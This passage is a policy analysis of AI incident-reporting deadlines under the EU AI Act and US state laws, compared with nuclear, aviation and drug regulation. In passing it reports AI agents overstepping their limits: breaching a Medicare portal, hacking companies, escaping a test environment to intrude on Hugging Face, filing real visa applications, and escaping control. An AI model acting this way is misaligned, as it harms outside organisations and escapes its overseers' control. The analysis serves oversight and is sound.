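Under the same regulation, time periods in the AI Act start on the working day after the event. If this applies to the two-week notice, a provider that learns on a Friday that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP would start counting on Monday.

### What determines the amount

The state laws give courts only one criterion, the "severity of the violation". They don't define it, but a judge would presumably consider how dangerous the incident was, how late the report came and whether the company hid anything on purpose. The penalty clauses don't require the Attorney General to prove intent or negligence.

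The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider whose honest compute estimate turned out slightly too low would therefore have a good defence, while one that avoided making an estimate probably would not. When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. Before imposing it, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

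Losing access to the European market could cost more than a fine. A Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", Cornelißen reported. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, provided it finds on first examination that the provider broke the Act. If the $20 billion company earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, losing those sales for 44 days would cost about as much as the maximum fine. The Commission is unlikely to take a model off the market merely because a report was late, but it might if the missing report concerned a model that was still dangerous.

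### Two fines for late data-breach notices

Regulators rarely impose the maximum, as two fines under the GDPR's 72-hour rule show.

| Company | Regulator | Days late | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Ireland's Data Protection Commission, 2020 | About 2 | €450,000 |
| Booking.com | Dutch Data Protection Authority, 2021 | 22 | €475,000 |

Booking.com learned on 13 January 2019 that criminals had obtained customers' data through hotels in the United Arab Emirates, but did not notify the Dutch authority until 7 February. Its fine came to about €21,600 per day of delay, compared with €225,000 per day for Twitter, whose fine also covered poor records. The size of the fines evidently did not depend mainly on the length of the delay.

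The GDPR allows fines for a late notice of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher. Twitter had a turnover of about $3 billion, so its maximum fine was about $60 million, and it paid less than 1% of that. The Irish regulator had proposed an even smaller fine, which the European Data Protection Board told it to raise. If the Commission fined the $20 billion AI company the same share of the maximum, the company would pay about $5 million instead of the full $600 million.

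### When silence would pay

A company that cared only about money would stay silent if reporting cost more than the expected cost of getting caught:

C > p × (F + L)

C is the cost of reporting, p is the chance that the authorities discover the missing report and penalise the company, F is the fine, and L is the company's other losses if it is penalised, such as those from lawsuits and departing customers. Suppose reporting would cost $10 million, mainly because officials' questions would delay a product launch.

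| Penalty | Fine | Other losses | Silence pays if the chance of getting caught is |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum | $1 million | None | Anything, even 100% |
| First-violation maximum in all three states | $3 million | None | Anything, even 100% |
| EU fine at Twitter's share of the maximum | $5 million | None | Anything, even 100% |
| EU maximum | $600 million | None | Below 1.7% |
| California's maximum, with other losses | $1 million | $200 million | Below 5% |

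Reporting will often cost far less than $10 million, since the state reports are short and confidential. If reporting took only $50,000 of staff and lawyers' time, California's maximum penalty would make staying silent more expensive on average than reporting whenever the chance of getting caught was above 5%. The state penalties are therefore large enough to discourage carelessness, but too small to stop a company from hiding something that could delay a major product.

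In the last row of the table, nearly all the deterrence comes from the other losses. The $200 million figure is invented, but such losses can be much larger than the state penalties. Business customers might leave a supplier that concealed an attack, and investors might sue if it misled them. Attorneys general can also use broader laws, as California's has done over the Hugging Face intrusion.

Victims can't sue under the New York or Illinois Acts, but they can bring ordinary claims such as negligence. Suppose a developer learned that its model had attacked a hospital but said nothing, and a week later the model attacked a second hospital. The second hospital could argue that a prompt warning would have let it protect itself, and the missed deadline would help show that the developer had been careless. The developer could reply that someone else caused the harm, a defence that New York's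 law expressly preserves.

The threat of lawsuits can also discourage reporting. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, but a court might still order a company to give its report to a victim's lawyers. A company might wait until its own lawyers have checked every sentence, or decide that a doubtful incident doesn't need to be reported. A clear rule that victims' lawyers can't use the report itself as an admission would reduce this problem without protecting a company that didn't report.

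### How a missed deadline comes to light

Regulators are probably most likely to learn of a missed notification from employees. California protects any employee who tells the authorities that their company has broken SB 53, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. But only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents are protected for reporting a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken.

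LawAI identifies several weaknesses in these protections. The protections exclude contractors, who often do safety testing. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary includes contractors, but legislators removed them before passing the bill. New York's general whistleblower law does cover contractors. In California, the government penalty for retaliating against an employee is at most $10,000, which is 1% of the maximum penalty for failing to report the incident, though the employee can also sue for damages.

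Employees may not know whether their company has filed a report, because the reports are confidential. LawAI points out that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed one, so that nobody mistakenly reports the company for failing to file.

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will see companies' internal documents every year. The audit covers the section of the Act that requires frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, so an auditor should notice a missing summary. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, but an auditor might still find an unreported incident while checking whether the company followed its own incident procedures. Even so, an incident from January 2027 could stay hidden for at least a year before the first audit. The company must send the state a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

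Victims can sometimes prove that an attack happened and when, as Hugging Face did in July. But they may not know whose model was responsible, and they can't find out whether the developer filed a report. If a victim reports the attack to Cal OES, officials there can check for a matching report from a developer.

The Commission can request information directly from providers and fine them for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer, with the same maximum fine as for the original infringement. A provider that has missed a deadline therefore risks a second fine if it lies about it. State attorneys general may have to subpoena similar information, as California's did with OpenAI.

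These powers work only if officials can check the answers. In an open letter in November, campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reported that they urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. If a provider understated its training compute, the Commission might never know that a two-week notice had been due.

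### Enforcement up to December 2026

No authority appears to have penalised a company for a late or missing notification under any of these laws. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and California does not seem to have brought a case under SB 53.

The most detailed public allegations of SB 53 violations come from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess every new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give the model a tier from one to three for each risk. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

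OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements. That doesn't explain the missing tiers, and according to the Midas Project the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI might have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, but SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

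These allegations concern OpenAI's framework and published documents, not a late notice to Cal OES. If a court found three violations, the penalty would be at most $3 million.

The Commission has been more active, but so far it has only asked questions. Its first requests, in late August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler noted that providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55, which requires them to report serious incidents. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order".

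By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organisations (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). It did so because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission was also asking about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

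In early December, Stanciuc relayed a Bloomberg report that the decision on formal proceedings against the two companies could be delayed until January. Any case may focus on how the companies assessed risks rather than when they notified the Commission, so even the first case under the Act may not show what happens to a company that reports too late.

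## What deadlines in nuclear power, aviation, medicine and infrastructure show

No authority has yet penalised an AI developer for notifying it late, so there is little direct evidence on which deadlines work. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and medicine have used similar deadlines for decades, and the US government is finalising some for critical infrastructure.

| System | First notice | Fuller report |
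|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | 1, 4 or 8 hours, depending on severity | 60 days after discovery |
| US aviation | Immediately | 10 days after an accident |
| EU aviation | 72 hours for an employee to tell the employer, then 72 hours for the employer to tell the authority | First analysis within 30 days, final one normally within three months |
| US drug trials | 7 days for unexpected reactions that kill or threaten life, 15 days for other serious risks | As soon as new information is available |
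| US critical infrastructure (not yet in force) | 24 hours after paying a ransom, 72 hours for other serious cyber incidents | When substantial new information emerges |

### Nuclear plants

Under the rule 10 CFR 50.72, the operator of a US nuclear plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one hour of declaring an emergency. It has four hours to report events such as an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor, and eight hours to report less urgent events, such as discovering serious damage to a safety barrier or sending a contaminated worker to hospital.

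Most of these events can happen without injuring anyone. The NRC says it wants immediate reports because it may have to act at once to protect the public or may need accurate information to respond to public concern. Operators must also call within four hours about a safety event if they plan a news release on it. A similar clause in an AI law would stop regulators from learning of an incident through a company's blog post.

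An operator could delay the one-hour deadline by not declaring an emergency, much as a developer in New York might delay its "determination". The NRC addresses this with a second time limit. Each plant has measurable emergency action levels, such as a radiation reading, and its operator must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of seeing signs that the plant has exceeded a level. None of the three state AI laws limits how long a developer can take to assess a warning.

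For most reportable events, the operator must also send a written report within 60 days of discovery, under 10 CFR 50.73. The report covers the cause, the safety consequences, the planned corrections and any similar events at the plant. If later analysis shows that an event did not meet the criteria, the operator can retract its original call, and the NRC publishes the retraction. The state AI laws let developers amend reports but have no provision for withdrawing them. In the Marseille example, where the developer learned after filing that its agents had obeyed a user, a formal retraction would have been the clearest correction.

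### Aviation

An aircraft operator in the US must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) "immediately" of any accident, which roughly means a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. It must do the same for a list of serious incidents, including in-flight fires, flight control failures and crew members too ill to do their jobs. The operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but must file one for a serious incident only if the NTSB asks. It must also preserve the wreckage and recordings for investigators.

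"Immediately" is a workable standard here because operators can check an event against the list. The White House's Super Intelligence Force made a similar demand of AI developers in October 2026, but they have no such list. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic had disclosed that a model in testing could not load a practice form, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Unless that process specifies which events count, each company will have to decide whether an episode like this one, in which the department processed none of the applications, is an incident.

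Under the EU's Regulation 376/2014, pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and certain others have 72 hours to report, usually to their employer, an event that may pose a significant safety risk. The employer then has 72 hours from learning of the event to tell the national authority, so the authority might not hear for six days. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the first results of its analysis within 30 days of the employee's report. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

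This arrangement would help with the problem of whose knowledge counts as the company's, which the AI laws leave to the courts. If OpenAI's staff had been required to report warning signs internally within 72 hours, the signs that one team saw in late May 2026 would probably have reached the company's leaders by early June, a month before the July outage.

### Drug trials

Under 21 CFR 312.32, a company that sponsors a US drug trial must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the doctors running the trial about a reaction if it is serious and unexpected and there is evidence that the drug caused it. The company has 15 days from determining that the reaction qualifies. If the reaction killed the patient or threatened their life, the company has 7 days from first receiving the information.

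The clock therefore starts earlier for the most dangerous events. New York and Illinois may have done the opposite with their 24-hour rule for urgent dangers.

Sponsors must also promptly review safety information from any source, which makes it harder to avoid a deadline by leaving reports unread. They must send follow-up information as soon as they have it, and can use a follow-up report to say they no longer think the drug was responsible.

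The same rule gives a sponsor 15 days to report animal or test-tube findings that suggest a significant risk to people taking the drug. The sponsor must report them even if no patient has been harmed or another organisation ran the tests. This is the closest precedent in any of these systems for a deadline on reporting a dangerous capability.

### Critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many companies in sectors such as energy, water and health care to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They will have 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and 24 hours from when they pay a ransom. The 24-hour limit starts with a payment, so the starting time is easy to prove. Compliance Hub's *CIRCIA Final Rule CISA Cyber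 Incident Reporting 2026* adds that companies must send a supplemental report when they obtain substantially new or different information.

The Act also prevents litigants from using a report as evidence and limits regulators' use of it in enforcement. AI developers have no comparable protection under the state laws.

None of these duties is in force, because they depend on a final rule that CISA should have issued by October 2025. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that the draft text was not public, so nobody outside government could tell how far CISA had changed its 2024 proposal. For now, only federal civilian agencies must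 report to CISA.

Businesses objected that the proposed definition of an incident would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. CISA expected its proposal to cover about 316,000 organisations, so the number of reports could be large.

### Too many reports and too few

Drug trials show that a deadline can produce many uninformative reports. In 2016, Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA reported that they had audited 160 expedited reports sent to the agency's cancer drug office the year before and found only 22 (14%) informative. The office had received about 17,700 expedited reports a year between 2006 and 2014. If the same share of those were informative, its staff had to find about 2,400 informative reports a year among 15,300 others.

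Cancer patients often become seriously ill from their disease, so a single case rarely shows whether the drug was responsible. Sponsors probably reported doubtful cases anyway because they risked more by leaving a case out than by reporting it. The FDA had already tried to reduce such reports with a 2010 rule that asked sponsors to compare rates of illness across a whole trial when a single case would reveal little. The audit suggests that changing the definition was not enough to change what sponsors did.

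Deadlines also don't ensure that urgent reports arrive on time. Paul Ma and colleagues found in 2015 that drug manufacturers had missed the FDA's 15-day limit for about 10% of serious and unexpected reactions to drugs already on sale. Reports involving a death were more likely to be late. Many other reactions never reach a regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. That figure comes mainly from systems that rely on busy doctors, who have less reason to report than a company facing a penalty.

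Aviation has had more success with reporting that doesn't lead to punishment. In the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally can't use the reports to punish the people who file them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by filing within 10 days, unless the event involved an accident or a crime. The deadline therefore gives pilots an incentive to report promptly.

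Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, report that the Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since the 1970s and has revealed hazards that other sources missed. The total doesn't show what share of events people report. The FAA encourages but doesn't require reports of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, and one study estimated that 91% of these collisions were reported.

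The railway version, which NASA also runs, did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral operator were evidently not enough without the industry's support.

The best evidence that mandatory reporting reduces harm comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by about 10%. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13%.

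### How far the comparison holds for AI

A nuclear operator can read a radiation gauge and an airline knows when an engine has caught fire, whereas an AI developer often has to interpret the results of tests it designed itself. OpenAI took almost four weeks to confirm a Critical capability in Astra after suspecting it. An emergency action level for a model would therefore be far less precise than one for a reactor.

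Nuclear regulators can also check what operators tell them. The NRC stations resident inspectors at operating plants, and a parallel federal rule requires operators to switch on data links to the NRC after declaring certain emergencies. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an AI developer's report can be hard to confirm beyond what the developer chooses to disclose, unless outsiders have access to its internal models.

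The NRC also knows which faults tend to come before worse ones, because American reactors have run for thousands of reactor-years. But developers replace frontier models within months, and one model's record may be a poor guide to the next.

Wei and Heim doubt that the FAA's voluntary systems would transfer easily to AI. AI companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical data. They also have almost no unions, and unions help run one of the FAA's other reporting programmes. The collaboration that works in aviation could also leave an AI regulator too close to the companies it oversees.

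AI should be easier in other respects, because there are only a few frontier developers and their systems can log nearly everything a model does. Drug trials are the best comparison, because a drug's sponsor, like an AI developer, runs its own tests and must judge an uncertain cause. But the FDA receives the plan for a new drug's first US trial at least 30 days before it starts, and can stop the trial. AI developers don't have to show their test plans to any state AI office, so a deadline for reporting results would also need a rule on which tests to run.

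In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models. Hospitals and power companies will often see harm that a developer can't. This is a good reason to link CISA's reports with those of the AI regulators, but linking them doesn't help with a model that only its developer has used.

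### A short notice and then a full report

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then told the government by writing to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

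A two-stage duty requires an early notice and then a fuller report, so a company has no excuse to delay notice until it finishes investigating. Wei and Heim think this may suit severe AI incidents, since officials can decide whether to respond while the company continues to investigate. The state laws require the first report but make amending it optional.

Arnold and Llerena argue that a fuller report on the Hugging Face intrusion should have explained, among other things, how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how it would restart testing safely. Few companies could answer all of these questions within 72 hours, but a first notice need only cover what happened, whether it is continuing and who may be affected.

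The second deadline should run from discovery, as it does at nuclear plants. The EU's Code of Practice instead counts its 60 days from when the incident is resolved. In the example of the weights stolen in March 2027, counting from discovery would bring the final report forward by 79 days, from 27 July to 9 May.

The main objection is that writing reports takes engineers away from the emergency. Arnold and Llerena would therefore reserve the fastest deadlines for the few incidents that need a rapid response, and allow more time for most others, perhaps including the Hugging Face intrusion. Their argument is convincing for the full report but weaker for a notice of a few sentences, especially if other companies may have the same security flaw.

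### Reporting events that hurt nobody

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that most policy definitions of an incident, including the one in the EU's AI Act, require harm to have already occurred. Regulators who use these definitions miss most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

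Zaheed Kara recommends in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that mandatory reports cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara would also require companies to preserve specified data, as aircraft operators must, and would have independent investigators examine the most serious cases. Arnold and Llerena would at least add stolen weights and loss of control that causes no harm. More generally, they would require companies to report the facts most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or signs of advanced biological or hacking abilities.

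*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives three conditions that together justify escalating an incident before anyone is hurt:

- there is little time to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts;
- no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm it leads to.

The theft of a powerful model's weights could easily meet all three. The developer knows what the thief took but not how the thief is using it, and may be unable to get it back. The 20 visa applications would meet none of them clearly, so they belong in a routine report.

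The drug-trial audit shows the risk of sending regulators too many uninformative reports, but the numbers in AI are smaller. If 15 developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, about as many as OpenAI disclosed to California's Attorney General, officials would receive 1,200 reports, or about five per working day. A specialist office could read that many, though a state emergency agency might struggle. The number would grow quickly if the definition of loss of control included every time a model tried something forbidden and failed.

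Companies may also keep quiet if a report can lead to a penalty. Wei and Heim explain that a single system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, and that specialists agree no one should be punished for reporting their own near misses. Illinois's plan to send incident reports straight to the Attorney General, who also enforces the law, therefore suits deaths and concealed attacks better than near misses.

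Kara proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Aviation's 10-day rule is a good model, because a company that waited longer would lose the protection. The protection should cover the report and honest mistakes, but not reckless testing. Otherwise a company could gain immunity for a dangerous experiment by confessing within 10 days.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests another incentive for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. The deposit might influence a small company, but it would have to be very large to matter to one with $20 billion in revenue.

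Herbosch also wants stronger incentives for voluntary reports in the EU and a broader reading of the existing duty. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach. A clearer definition would probably help more than an incentive here, since the company could then know whether it had to report.

### Notice of a dangerous capability

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear how they have used the agreement, but it weakens the objection that such findings are too vague or too secret to report to anyone outside the company.

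Legislators could word a deadline like the drug rule on laboratory findings, which applies when results "suggest" a significant risk, so a sponsor can't wait for proof. Under that wording, OpenAI's notice about Astra would have been due on 21 August, 13 days before the model's release. If later tests had shown that Astra fell short of the threshold, OpenAI could have retracted the notice.

A capability finding alone would often not meet the second escalation condition, because a model that can attack a power grid may be secure and well controlled. A deadline of hours would therefore be hard to justify. Fifteen days would give officials time to ask about security, arrange their own tests or prepare a warning for companies that run vulnerable systems. A shorter deadline would make sense only if officials were ready to act sooner.

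Requiring tests at set points in training would make this duty harder to avoid, and the regulator could define a few common thresholds for the worst risks. Choosing the tests would still be difficult, and a developer might honestly disagree with an official about what they showed. Less honest companies could exploit vague wording. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers avoided giving US regulators documents about defects by denying that the problems were related to safety, in one case before recalling cars for those same problems.

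### Periodic reports

Arnold and Llerena think periodic reports will become more useful as companies keep more of their best models in-house. They cite an argument from METR and others that such reports save time and avoid a rush to finish assessments just before a release. The reports would also let companies combine and anonymise some findings, so that a developer doesn't suffer for discovering more problems than its competitors.

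Drug regulation uses both routine and expedited reports. After approval, a US manufacturer normally sends the FDA a safety report every quarter for three years and then every year, and also reports serious unexpected reactions within 15 days. The routine reports reveal patterns among minor events, and the expedited ones alert the FDA to serious dangers before the next routine report is due. The state AI laws require quarterly summaries but no expedited report of a dangerous test result.

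Periodic reports would also be the best place for minor near misses. A company could give the number of each kind, describe the most informative ones and answer questions about the rest. Charnock and colleagues suggest studying standard templates that could make reports comparable without dictating too much of their content. Templates would reduce costs too, especially for companies that report to several governments. In American cybersecurity, where reporting has lacked coordination, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap.

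### Letting regulators change the rules

The NRC has both tightened and relaxed its deadlines. When it proposed a four-hour limit for facilities that store spent nuclear fuel, some people objected that officials might need to protect the public within minutes. The agency responded by explicitly requiring operators to report emergencies within one hour of declaring them (NRC 1994). It later relaxed rules that produced little useful information. Its 2000 amendments for reactors, effective January 2001, extended the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60 and gave operators eight hours to report many less urgent events.

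AI regulators will need similar flexibility. Arnold and Llerena want them to have narrow rulemaking powers over incident reports and the use of non-public models, partly because events that are surprising today may soon become routine and no longer need reporting. They would also give regulators powers to investigate, since officials can't predict every question they will need to ask. In a Carnegie report, Ziosi and co-authors write that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years. They also call on the state to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

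New York's office can already consider further reporting requirements, whereas California's legislature would have to change the deadline or the definition. Writing for AEI, John Bailey argues that legislators can't rewrite detailed rules as fast as AI changes, which supports giving regulators this power. But CIRCIA shows the danger of making a duty depend on a rule that nobody has written. More than four and a half years after Congress passed the Act, its 72-hour deadline still doesn't apply to any private company.

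A legislature can avoid that delay by putting a default deadline and a short list of events in the law, and letting the regulator revise them. One possible version would borrow from all four industries:

| Event | First notice | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A model is still acting outside its developer's control | 24 hours after the first credible warning | Full report 60 days after discovery |
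| Someone steals a model's weights, or a model escapes and the developer contains it | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Full report 60 days after discovery |
| Tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold for severe harm | 15 days after the result | Further results, or a retraction |
| Minor near misses | In the next quarterly report | Details if the regulator asks |

The first row would be the hardest to draft well. If a single automated alert counted as a credible warning, a developer might have to send hundreds of notices a month. One solution is to start the 24 hours only when a member of staff has reviewed the alert and found no innocent explanation, and to set a separate time limit for that review.
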